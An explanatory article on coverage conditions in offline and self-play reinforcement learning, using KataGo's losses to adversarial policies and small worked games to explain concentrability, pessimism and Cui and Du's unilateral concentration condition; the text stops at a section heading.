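# Coverage conditions and the exploitable states that self-trained agents miss

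## What do coverage, self-play and exploitability mean?

In reinforcement learning, coverage is the extent to which the training data contains the situations a program will face in use. KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that its strongest version at the time lost more than 97% of its games against an opponent that loses to amateurs.

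KataGo is very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, and most people in the Go world had expected him to lose even on those terms, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The weak opponent wins by steering KataGo into positions it misjudges. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ruled out the type of neural network as the cause and named self-play as a likely one, since a program that only plays copies of itself may stop exploring. This is a conjecture about data, and the theory of offline reinforcement learning has exact terms for it.

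### A game small enough to write out

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program, called the agent. At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and enters the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In Go, the state is roughly the board position, and an action is a move. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Writers on games often call a policy a "strategy".

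A two-player zero-sum Markov game adds an opponent. Both players' actions now determine the reward and the chances of each next state, and whatever one player gains the other loses. Here is one with four states:

- In the **start**, the agent goes left, to the middle, or right, to the detour.
- In the **middle**, the opponent settles, which ends the game in a draw, or provokes, which leads to the trap.
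- In the **trap**, the agent answers the provocation and wins, or ignores it and loses.
- In the **detour**, the opponent captures, and the agent loses, or settles for a draw.

A win counts +1 for the agent, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

The value function gives the expected total reward from each state onwards when both players follow stated policies. Suppose the agent goes left and would answer in the trap, while the opponent provokes in 20% of games. The trap is then worth +1, and the middle is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Occupancy, written d, is the probability with which given policies visit each state, or each state and action. For this pair of players it is 1 for the start and the middle, 0.2 for the trap and 0 for the detour. (In longer games, where a state can recur, theorists either compute occupancy separately for each time step or take a weighted average over steps.)

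A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent. The opponent's best response to an agent that goes left and ignores provocations is always to provoke, and the agent then scores −1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing policy alone. In the four-state game, the agent's equilibrium policy is to go left and to answer in the trap, and the opponent's is to settle in the middle and capture in the detour. The result is a draw. A zero-sum Markov game can have several equilibria, but they all give the same expected result, called the value of the game, which is 0 here.

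Equilibrium policies often have to be random. In rock-paper-scissors, where the players choose simultaneously, each must play every option a third of the time. Equilibrium policies in Go and the four-state game don't have to be random, because the players take turns and see everything.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard. It is the amount a best response gains against the policy beyond the value of the game. The agent that ignores provocations scores −1 against its best response in a game worth 0, so its exploitability is 1. Papers differ in how they score a pair of policies. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) adds the two players' exploitabilities and calls the sum the duality gap. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues,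 2026) takes the average. Either number is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program, because Go has about 10^172 possible states, too many to compute a true best response. But as Wang and colleagues point out, any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound. If the players swap colours evenly, the value of the game is 0 by symmetry. An opponent that wins 97 games in 100 therefore shows an exploitability of at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Researchers call the fixed program under attack the victim and the opponent trained to beat it the adversary.

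An agent's results against itself do not measure its exploitability. If the agent that ignores provocations plays an opponent that never provokes, every game is a draw, which is the value of the game, but the exploitability is still 1. Zhou and Wei (2026) give the same warning about their own guarantee in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*. The guarantee bounds the difference between the value of a game and what a jointly trained pair of policies achieves, but it does not certify the pair as an approximate equilibrium. That would require checking separately how much each side could gain by deviating alone.

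### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states. Unlike an online agent, it cannot try out policies and see what happens. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials and online teaching as settings that call for offline learning, because experiments on patients or students can do harm and nobody has a good simulator of either. Whoever collected the record followed some policy, and the agent must learn a better one from that record.

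The natural way to judge such a record is to compare it with the policy of interest. The data distribution, ρ, is how often each state and action appears in the data. The density ratio, d/ρ, is the policy's occupancy d divided by ρ. If the policy visits the trap in 20% of games and the data contain it in 1%, the ratio is 0.20/0.01 = 20. If the data never contain the trap, the ratio is infinite. Jiang and Xie set 0/0 to 0 for states and actions that neither the policy nor the data include, so a gap in the data counts only if the policy reaches it.

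We divide rather than subtract because the ratio limits how much the average error can grow between training and use. Suppose that the agent's estimate of the trap's value is off by 0.5 and its other estimates are exact. The average error is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 over the games in the data, but 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.1 over the games that the policy plays, which is 20 times as much. In general, the average error in use is at most the largest density ratio times the average error on the data. If the ratio is infinite, there is no such bound. For example, an agent whose data lack the trap would have an average error of zero in training and could still be off by 0.1 on average in play.

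Cui and Du therefore say that a dataset covers a policy when the density ratio is finite everywhere. The condition applies to actions as well as states. If a dataset records a thousand visits to the trap but the players ignored the provocation every time, the ratio for answering it is still infinite, and the agent has no evidence of what would have happened if they had answered. Most theorems in the field assume a limit on concentrability, which is the largest density ratio over some stated set of policies.

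An infinite ratio removes the guarantee that the agent will not go wrong, but it does not prove that the agent will. A neural network applies what it learned in one state to similar states, and Jiang and Xie describe cases in which data that contain all the relevant features are enough even though some states never occur. One has to test whether a particular network generalises correctly.

### The self-play loop

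Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, use "self-play" for any training in which an agent plays copies or past versions of itself. KataGo's version descends from the AlphaGo family of programs by the company DeepMind. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, sets out the loop of one of them, AlphaGo Zero, in enough detail to follow it round:

1. The current network plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move a tree search runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, with the same network judging the moves of both sides.
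2. The program stores every position together with the search's choice of move and the eventual winner.
3. The new games enter a buffer that holds the latest 500,000 games, and the oldest ones drop out.
4. Training adjusts the network on positions sampled at random from the buffer, so that it imitates the search's choices and predicts the winner.
5. The adjusted network starts the next 25,000 games.

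AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 196 rounds. The search drives the improvement because the network chooses better moves with it than without it, and step 4 then trains the network to choose those moves without searching.

This is online learning, because the agent's own play keeps supplying fresh data. Step 4, however, is a small offline learning problem, because the buffer is a fixed dataset while the network trains. The buffer's data distribution ρ is a mixture of the occupancies of the last twenty versions of the agent playing themselves. We can therefore ask whether the buffer covers any given policy, for either side. The theory doesn't fit perfectly, because proofs about offline learning usually assume that each recorded step is an independent draw, while the positions in a single Go game are closely related. The more important difference is that the loop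 continues, so a state that is absent in one round may appear in the next.

A state turns up in self-play only if some version of the agent brings it about. In the four-state game, suppose one network plays both sides. Early versions happen to answer in the trap, so provoking loses, and later versions stop provoking. With a buffer of AlphaGo Zero's proportions, the last recorded example of the trap drops out twenty rounds later. Training keeps changing the network's weights to fit the other states. If this shifts its choice in the trap from answering to ignoring, no example in the buffer corrects it, and the two sides still draw every game.

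Designers of self-play programs know about the danger in general terms. Plaat lists coverage of the state space among the conditions for stable self-play, and credits AlphaGo Zero's success partly to the number of games and to random noise in the search, which gives every move some chance of being tried. This noise makes true zeros in ρ rare but does less to prevent very small values. A position that arises in one self-play game in ten million has a positive frequency and a finite density ratio, yet a run of 4.9 million games has a 61% chance of never containing it. Playing more games makes a rare state more likely to appear at least once, but does not increase its share of the data, on which the density ratio depends.

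### States that an opponent can bring about

Once training ends, the agent's policy μ is normally fixed, but the opponent may follow any policy ν that the rules allow. We call a state s adversarially reachable if it has positive occupancy, d(s) > 0, under the pair (μ, ν) for at least one ν. The absent states that should worry the agent's owner are the adversarially reachable ones. Zhou and Wei build the same idea into their training method, which occasionally lets one side depart from the current pair of policies to collect data on "deviations that the target pair may not visit".

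For the agent that goes left and ignores provocations, trained without noise against a copy that always settles, the four states compare as follows.

| State | Share of self-play games | Share of games against the best response | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Middle | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Trap | 0% | 100% | infinite |
| Detour | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Neither the trap nor the detour appears in the data. The trap is adversarially reachable because an opponent can force it at any time, but no opponent can force the detour, since only the agent can turn right and it never does.

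States like the detour can still matter to how well the agent plays. If the detour were a certain win, the value of the game would be +1, the agent would be giving up that win in every game, and its exploitability would rise from 1 to 2. But this loss would come from failing to find better play, as human beginners often do. An adversary has no reason to lead the agent to the detour, so a search for states that an adversary can steer towards may leave it out.

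A state can be adversarially reachable even if the chance of reaching it is tiny. In a game with finitely many moves, an opponent that picks its moves at random has some chance of reaching every adversarially reachable state. With 200 legal moves a turn, a line of play that needs 20 particular moves from this random opponent comes up about once in 10^46 games. Random testing would not find it, but an adversary that trains against the fixed victim can, because it learns which moves bring the victim closer to a mistake.

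The set of adversarially reachable states also changes whenever the agent does. If more training led the agent to turn right in one game in ten, the detour would become adversarially reachable, and so would every state an opponent could reach from it.

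## How much must the data cover when a single agent learns?

An opponent whose policy never changes is part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon. If the opponent in the four-state game provokes in 20% of games whatever the agent does, the game has only one learner, and the single-agent theory of offline learning applies. The density ratio d/ρ again limits how much an average error can grow, but in a game of many steps, errors at one step also contribute to errors at others, so a proof must track them from the data to the final score.

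### From errors on the data to losses in play

Chen and Jiang simplify the standard proof in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using a definition they credit to a 2003 paper by Munos. Their agent learns f, an estimate of the total reward it can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then plays as well as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is just below 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can collect a discounted total of more than 10.

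The true values, Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of this equation when f replaces Q*. Suppose training has reduced the root-mean-square Bellman error on the data to e. The proof then has three steps.

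1. **Change of distribution.** The average squared error over the states and actions that a policy visits is the sum of d × error². Since d = (d/ρ) × ρ, and d/ρ never exceeds the concentrability C, the sum is at most C times the average squared error on the data. After taking square roots, the error in play is at most √C × e.
2. **Accumulation.** The estimate f differs from Q* at a given state and action because of the Bellman error there and because of γ times the difference at the next state. The next state adds its own Bellman error, and so on. The total is at most √C × e × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = √C × e/(1 − γ).
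3. **Choice.** The agent takes the action with the highest f. It picks a worse action only if f overrates that action or underrates the best one, so each choice costs at most two such errors. Adding up the discounted costs over the whole game gives a loss of at most 2√C × e/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.001, a concentrability of 25 limits the loss to 1 point out of a possible 10. A concentrability of 2,500 raises the limit to 10, so the bound no longer rules out any possible loss.

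The agent can keep e small with fitted Q-iteration. It starts from any f, computes for each recorded step the reward plus γ times the best f in the next state, fits a new f to these targets, and repeats. Chen and Jiang prove that the number of recorded steps needed grows in proportion to the concentrability C and to the inverse square of the loss we accept, so halving that loss takes four times as much data.

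In steps 2 and 3, the distribution d depends partly on the policy the agent learns. Nobody knows that policy in advance, because it depends on the data and on the errors in f, so the proof defines C as the largest density ratio over all policies the agent could follow. Theorists call this all-policy concentrability.

### Covering every policy or only the best one

All-policy concentrability is finite only if the data cover every state and action that any policy could reach. Suppose a dataset records an agent playing the four-state game against the opponent that provokes in 20% of games. The agent always went left and answered half the provocations. The best policy against this opponent is to go left and always answer. It answers a provocation in 20% of games, compared with 10% in the data, so its largest density ratio is 2. But another policy turns right, and the data contain no right turns,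 so the all-policy concentrability is infinite.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) raises the same objection, using a choice between two actions where the data mostly contain the good one. Finding a good policy should be easy, but the theory requires a limit that also covers policies choosing the bad action. In longer problems, the required C can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

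Collecting better data does not always help. Chen and Jiang describe a tree in which the agent chooses a branch at every step and can receive a reward only at the end. The probability of reward is 1/2 at every endpoint except one, where it is slightly higher. With two branches at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 endpoints. However we spread the data over them, at least one endpoint gets no more than 1/1,048,576 of it, and some policy always reaches that endpoint. The concentrability is therefore at least 1,048,576 for every dataset. Chen and Jiang used such trees to prove that, without some restriction on the environment, no algorithm can learn from a reasonable amount of data, even if it chooses the data distribution.

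Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, required only that the data cover one optimal policy. Single-policy concentrability, C*, is the largest density ratio for that policy alone. It is 2 in the four-state example. It equals 1 when an optimal expert supplied all the data, in which case the agent can simply imitate the expert, and it rises as data from other behaviour is mixed in.

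C* is hard to use as a diagnostic. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, its definition refers to the optimal policy, which the agent is trying to find, so nobody can compute C* exactly from the data. The algorithms in the next part do not require its value, though their guarantees depend on it.

### Why pessimism makes the weaker condition enough

An agent that trusts all its estimates equally can choose badly even when the data cover the best policy well. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two actions, a good one with an average reward of 1 and a bad one with an average reward of 0, both with noise of standard deviation 1. If the data contain 9,999 trials of the good action and one of the bad, C* is 1.0001, almost the best possible value. But in about 16% of such datasets, the single trial of the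 bad action gives a reward above 1, and an agent that picks the action with the highest observed average then picks the bad one. More trials of the good action would not change this.

Pessimism means subtracting a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty when there is less data. For a choice among A actions, Chen and colleagues use a penalty of √(2 ln(4A/δ)/n), where n is the number of trials of the action and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.03 for the action with 9,999 trials and 3.2 for the action with one. The good action now scores about 0.97. The bad action scores higher only if its single trial returns more than about 4.15, which happens in roughly one dataset in 60,000.

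The proof explains why coverage of the other actions stops mattering. Suppose every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, as the formula ensures with high probability. Then:

- The best action's true value is at most its estimate plus its penalty, which is its score plus twice its penalty.
- The chosen action has the highest score, so its score is at least the best action's score.
- The chosen action's true value is at least its score.

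Together these limit the loss to twice the penalty on the best action, regardless of the penalties on the other actions. The best action appears about N/C* times among N trials, so the loss shrinks in proportion to √(C*/N).

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) describe the same effect for problems with many steps. They split an agent's loss into an optimisation error and two estimation errors, which they call intrinsic uncertainty and spurious correlation. Intrinsic uncertainty is the error along the optimal policy's path, and no algorithm can remove it if the data contain little information about that path. Spurious correlation arises when a poorly covered path looks good by chance and the agent chooses it. A large enough penalty eliminates spurious correlation.

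When a task has many steps, the agent subtracts a penalty in every Bellman update. Actions missing from the data get the maximum penalty, so their estimated value falls to the lowest possible. Chen and colleagues show that the loss is then at most 2/(1 − γ) times the average penalty over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits.

The table gives the amount of data that guarantees a loss of at most ε, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, S is the number of states, and log|F| measures how many candidate value functions the agent can choose from.

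| Result | What the data must cover | Recorded steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Jiang, fitted Q-iteration | Every policy | C log\|F\| / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues, pessimism | One optimal policy | S C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²) |
| Chen and colleagues, pessimism with a sharper penalty | One optimal policy | S C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |

The sharper penalty accounts for how much the value of the next state varies, so it is small where the outcome of an action is predictable. With γ = 0.99, it cuts the amount of data required by a factor of 10,000. Chen and colleagues, who credit the result to a 2024 paper by Li and co-authors, also prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The same bound holds for a refined coefficient, clipped concentrability, which caps the optimal policy's occupancy at 1/S. A state that the optimal policy visits very often then no longer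 needs a matching share of the data.

An agent can need much less data when that data is near-expert. Rashidinejad and colleagues found that when C* is very close to 1, a pessimistic agent's loss falls as 1/N instead of the usual 1/√N, so 100 times as much data cuts the loss by a factor of 100 rather than 10. In the simplest case, where the agent makes a single choice among actions and C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the data. Picking the most common action then does better than pessimism, and its probability of error falls exponentially with N.

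Pessimism has practical drawbacks. The formula above counts how often each action occurs, which is useless when almost every state in the data is new, as in the middle of a Go game. The agent then needs another way to estimate its uncertainty. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a paper on learning rewards, notes that pessimism is harder to implement than acting on the best estimates.

Some researchers avoid explicit penalties. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) has the agent weight all the models of the environment that fit the data by their probability, rather than prepare for the worst of them. Its measure of coverage, Bayesian concentrability, averages over these models in the same way and is never larger than the corresponding worst-case measure. Data that look inadequate by the worst-case standard can therefore be adequate on average,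 although this offers little protection if an adversary chooses the case.

A pessimistic agent is also safe only if it can stay away from poorly covered states, which an opponent may be able to prevent.

### When good coverage is still not enough

The pessimistic bounds in the table grow with the number of states, S, so they are useless for Go. The bound for fitted Q-iteration doesn't include S because the method uses function approximation, which means generalising between states with a neural network or some other family of functions. Such bounds need assumptions about the family as well as the data.

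The weakest assumption is realizability, which means that the family contains the true value function Q*. Chen and Jiang's guarantee requires a stronger one, Bellman completeness. A Bellman update replaces each estimated value with the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. A family is complete if updating any function in it produces a function that is also in the family.

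An example with two states shows why this matters. State A leads to state B with no reward, and B leads to the end with a reward of 1. There is no discounting, so both states are worth 1. Suppose the family contains only two functions, the correct one, which gives both states the value 1, and another that gives both the value 0. Starting from the second function, the update gives A a target of 0, because B's current estimate is 0, and gives B a target of 1. Neither function matches both targets, so fitted Q-iteration picks the one with the smaller average error. If A makes up 60% of the data and B 40%, it picks the function that gives both states 0, and the next round starts from the same function.

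The agent never learns that A is worth anything, although the data cover both states well and the family includes the correct value function. It would choose a guaranteed reward of 0.5 over A. Adding a third function that gives A the value 0 and B the value 1 would fix this.

In this example, the correct function on its own forms a complete family, since updating it changes nothing, but adding the all-zero function makes the family incomplete. Making a network larger therefore does not ensure completeness, because the network can represent more functions but must also be able to represent their updates.

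The two-state failure concerns one algorithm, but Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm could avoid such failures in general. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They constructed problems with two actions, an all-policy concentrability of at most 16, and a family of just two functions that contains the true value function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows without limit, at least in proportion to the cube root of the number of states. For 10^18 states, that is about a million times some constant.

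The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. Their data include states that no policy can reach but that look misleadingly related to reachable ones. Self-play data cannot contain such states, but Foster and colleagues also show that, with data from actual policies, the number of samples must grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability or with 1/(1 − γ). The misleading states are then ones that policies reach often at some steps of the game and rarely at others.

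These are worst cases built to be hard, and they do not show that neural networks trained on games behave this way. But they do rule out a general theorem that good coverage plus a sufficiently expressive network guarantees good play. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, lists all-policy coverage with Bellman completeness among the combinations that do suffice. Stronger coverage can also replace completeness. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines one such condition, pushforward concentrability, which limits the density ratio for the outcome of every individual action as well as for whole policies. For pessimistic methods, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that earlier work had weakened either the assumption about data or the one about functions, and aims to weaken both at once.

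### Agents that gather their own data

An online agent can visit the states missing from its data, so the relevant limit is how good that data could become. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the smallest all-policy concentrability that any data distribution could achieve in a given environment, even one designed with perfect knowledge of the environment. Coverability depends on the environment and the set of policies under consideration, not on any dataset.

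Each state and action has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it at a given step. The coverability is the sum of these probabilities at the step where the sum is largest. Suppose we collect data for a step in proportion to these probabilities. If they add up to 50, each state and action gets a share of the data equal to 1/50 of its highest probability, so no density ratio exceeds 50. No other distribution can lower the largest ratio, because every share would have to be larger, and the shares would then add up to more than 1.

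The sum is small when different policies tend to reach the same states. In the 20-step tree, some policy reaches each endpoint with certainty, so coverability is 1,048,576. In a video game with millions of possible screens but only 30 underlying situations and 4 actions, coverability is at most 120, because the underlying situations determine what can happen.

Xie and colleagues proved that low coverability is enough for efficient online learning, provided that the agent's family of functions, F, is complete. Their agent uses an existing algorithm called GOLF, which keeps every value function consistent with its experience so far and follows the most optimistic one in each episode. The agent scores well if the optimism was justified, and otherwise collects data that rule that function out. After T episodes, the average loss per episode is at most about H√(C_cov × log|F|/T), apart from other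 logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode and C_cov is the coverability.

The agent never has to find the ideal data distribution. The proof treats each state and action as unfamiliar until the agent has visited it about as often as the ideal distribution would require. Until then, the agent's estimate of it may be badly wrong. But the total loss from visits to unfamiliar states and actions is at most 2 × C_cov at each step of the game, because the policies can differ in only a limited number of places.

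Optimism suits online learning and pessimism suits offline learning, because an online agent that overrates an untried action soon tries it and corrects the mistake, while an offline agent cannot try it. Xie and colleagues show that single-policy concentrability, which is enough for offline learning, is not enough for online exploration. In every environment, the optimal policy's own occupancy distribution covers that policy perfectly, so the existence of such a distribution does not show how hard the environment is to explore.

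In *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions?*, Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023) replace the largest density ratio in coverability with a kind of average, so that one rarely visited state no longer determines the value. This improves the bounds for ordinary performance. The average is less suited to measuring exploitability, because an opponent looks for the states to which it gives little weight.

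These results give no useful number for Go. If one agent chooses the moves for both sides, it can reach with certainty any position that can legally occur at move 100, so the coverability over all policies is at least the number of such positions. Self-play still produces very strong Go programs, so their networks must generalise across positions to a degree that this count does not measure.

### Why plain policy gradients can miss the end of a chain

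Low coverability also does little to help an agent that does not explore deliberately. Policy gradient methods, a common way to train such agents, have the agent play and then raise the probability of the actions that led to reward.

Theorists use the term "combination lock" for problems such as a chain of 20 states with two actions in each. The correct action leads to the next state, and the wrong one ends the episode with no reward. The correct action in the last state earns a reward of 1. Chen and Jiang cite this kind of problem as a case where standard methods fail even with some random exploration added.

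An agent that begins by choosing at random completes the chain with probability 1/2^20, or once in 1,048,576 episodes. All other episodes earn no reward, so in the simplest version of the method they leave the policy unchanged. The agent has a 91% chance of learning nothing in 100,000 episodes. With 40 states, it would need about a trillion episodes on average to earn its first reward.

The agent would learn slowly even without luck, if we calculated the average effect of all possible episodes exactly. Suppose each state has its own number θ, which sets the probability of the correct action there to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is the product of the 20 probabilities, and its slope with respect to any one θ is that product times (1 − p). At the start, the slope is 0.5/1,048,576, or about 0.0000005. With a step size of 1, the agent needs roughly 240,000 exact updates before it completes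 the chain in half its episodes, and p stays close to 0.5 for nearly all of them.

The chain is an easy environment by the standard of coverability. At any step, the agent is either in one particular state with two possible actions or out of the game. The coverability of a chain of any length is therefore 2, or 3 if we count being out of the game as a state. An optimistic agent that remembers which actions have failed finishes the 20-state chain within 21 episodes, because it makes each wrong choice at most once.

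The policy gradient agent fails because of the data its own policy produces. The optimal policy takes the correct action in the last state in every episode, but the random policy does so in one episode in 1,048,576, so C* is 1,048,576 for data from the random policy.

The mismatch coefficient measures this difficulty as the largest ratio between the optimal policy's occupancy of a state and the probability that a training episode starts there. Starting states matter because the policy gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. If 5% of episodes start in a state, every policy visits that state in at least 5% of episodes. The mismatch coefficient thus limits the density ratio between the optimal policy and the agent's current policy, and guarantees for policy gradient methods weaken as the coefficient grows. An early algorithm with such a guarantee is conservative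 policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Rashidinejad and colleagues name it as one of the few online methods that need coverage of only the optimal policy.

If every episode starts in the first state of the chain, the mismatch coefficient is infinite, because the optimal policy visits 19 states where no episode starts. If episodes start in each of the 20 states equally often, the ratio is 1/(1/20) = 20 for every state. One episode in 20 then starts in the last state, where a random choice succeeds half the time. Counting the other starting states, the agent earns its first reward after about 20 episodes on average, instead of a million. It soon learns what to do in the last state, which makes the second-to-last state easy to learn, and so on back to the first state.

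The method requires a simulator that can start from any state, as a Go program can, and a good choice of starting states. Starting equally often in each of S states gives a mismatch coefficient of up to S, which for Go would be about 10^172. A useful restart distribution therefore has to concentrate on the states that a good policy visits, so the designer must have some idea of which states those are before training has reached them.

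## What more must the data cover when there is an opponent?

A single agent that uses pessimism needs data on only one optimal policy, but with two players, data on one equilibrium pair are not enough. To recognise an equilibrium, a learner must know what either player would earn by changing policy alone, and equilibrium play contains no such changes. When both players in the four-state game follow their equilibrium policies, every recorded game goes left, the opponent settles, and the game ends in a draw. The data contain no provocation and no detour, so a learner cannot learn why the opponent settles or what the agent should do if the opponent provokes.

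### Two games with the same data

Cui and Du prove the point with two games in which both players choose once, simultaneously. The first player picks a row and wants a high payoff, and the second picks a column and wants a low one. The games differ in a single payoff.

| | Game 1, b₁ | Game 1, b₂ | Game 2, b₁ | Game 2, b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **a₂** | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

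In Game 1, the second player does better with b₁ whichever row the first player picks. Against b₁, the first player prefers a₁, so the only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁), with a value of 0.25. In Game 2, the first player does better with a₂ whichever column the second player picks, and the second player's best reply to a₂ is b₂. The only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂), with a value of 0.75.

Suppose the dataset contains (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₂) equally often, but never (a₂, b₁). Both games produce the same records, so no amount of this data can distinguish them. Yet each game's equilibrium pair makes up a third of the data, giving a density ratio of 3, which would be good coverage for a single agent.

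We can calculate how exploitable this ignorance makes the learner. Suppose the learner's first player picks a₂ with probability p. Its exploitability is 0.25p in Game 1 and at least 0.25(1 − p) in Game 2, so the two add up to at least 0.25 for any p. The same bound holds for the second player. The duality gaps in the two games therefore add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more.

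Cui and Du's theorem covers all games and datasets in which the data lack at most one deterministic deviation by one player from equilibrium, and the density ratios for all other such deviations are at most 2A + 2B, where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players. For every algorithm, this class includes a case in which the duality gap stays at 0.25 or more however much data the algorithm receives. Cui and Du conclude that no weaker coverage condition is enough in general, though particular games may still be learnable from less coverage.

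The example also works when the second player sees the first player's move before replying, as in Go. The data show that a₂ gives the first player 0.75 after the reply b₂, but they contain no case of the reply b₁. The move a₂ is best if b₁ would give the first player 1, but a blunder if b₁ would give 0.

### Covering every one-sided deviation

The condition that Cui and Du propose is called unilateral concentration. The data must cover every pair of policies in which one player keeps to an equilibrium policy and the other plays anything at all. Unilateral concentrability is the largest density ratio over these pairs:

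C* = min over equilibria (μ*, ν*) of max { d(μ*, ν)/ρ, d(μ, ν*)/ρ }

The maximum is taken over all policies μ and ν, all time steps, and all combinations of a state and one action per player. If a game has several equilibria, the definition uses the one that the data cover best. Cui and Du reuse the symbol C*, which also denotes single-policy concentrability in single-agent work.

Unilateral concentration lies between two simpler conditions. Single-strategy concentration requires data only on the equilibrium pair, while uniform concentration requires data on every state and every combination of actions. The table shows which of the four-state game's five possible runs each condition requires the data to cover.

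| Course of the game | Who departs from equilibrium | Single-strategy | Unilateral | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, settle | Nobody | Required | Required | Required |
| Left, provoke, answer | Opponent | | Required | Required |
| Right, capture | Agent | | Required | Required |
| Left, provoke, ignore | Both | | | Required |
| Right, settle | Both | | | Required |

A dataset split equally among the first three rows has a unilateral concentrability of 3. No dataset can have a lower value, because each of these rows is certain to occur under some one-sided deviation.

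The data omit the last two rows, but the learner does not need them. Answering a provocation wins, which is the best possible result, so the learner does not need data on the agent ignoring one. Capturing wins for the opponent, so data on the opponent settling in the detour is also unnecessary.

### A pessimistic algorithm for two players

Cui and Du's algorithm, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, makes each player pessimistic about its own prospects. It works backwards from the last step of the game:

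1. For each state and pair of actions, it estimates the reward and the chances of each next state from the data.
2. It builds two payoff tables for each state. The lower table subtracts a penalty from each estimated payoff, and the upper table adds the same amount. Payoffs cannot fall below the lowest possible total or rise above the highest.
3. It finds an equilibrium of each table, and uses the two equilibrium values as the lower and upper values of that state when it moves back one step.
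4. It gives the first player its policy from the lower tables and the second player its policy from the upper tables.

The proof shows why the opponent's side of the deviation must be unrestricted. Let μ̂ be the first player's learned policy, and let ν̲ be the second player's policy in the lower tables. Suppose all estimates are within their penalties of the truth. Then:

- The equilibrium policy μ* earns at least the value of the game against anyone, including ν̲.
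- The lower value is at most what μ̂ earns against its best response.
- In the lower tables μ̂ is a best response to ν̲, so μ* earns no more there than the lower value.

The exploitability of μ̂ is therefore at most the difference between the true and the pessimistic result of playing μ* against ν̲. That difference is at most twice the sum of the penalties in games between those two policies. Nobody knows ν̲ before seeing the data, so the condition requires the data to cover μ* against every possible opponent. The same argument applies to the second player with the roles reversed.

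The two matrix games show what happens when the condition fails. With plenty of data, the penalties on the three observed pairs are close to zero. The missing pair gets 0 in the lower table and 1 in the upper table, so the lower table is Game 1 and the upper table is Game 2. The first player chooses a₁ and the second chooses b₂, which is not an equilibrium of either game and has a duality gap of 0.5 in both.

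When unilateral concentrability is finite, a refined version of the algorithm has a duality gap of at most about

√(C*SABH³/n),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions for the two players, H is the number of steps in a game, and n is the number of recorded games. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and n must be at least C*SABH⁴. Take a game with 1,000 states, 10 actions for each player, 10 steps and a C* of 20. A duality gap of 0.1, when the total reward can be as high as 10, then takes about 200 billion recorded games.

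The factor AB appears because players who move simultaneously may need to randomise. Turn-based games always have an equilibrium without randomisation, and Cui and Du prove a bound of √(C*SH³/n) for them, which no algorithm can improve by more than logarithmic factors. This bound reduces the number of games needed in the example to 2 billion. It still isn't useful for Go, where S is more than 10^170.

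### Needing fewer games, states or deviations

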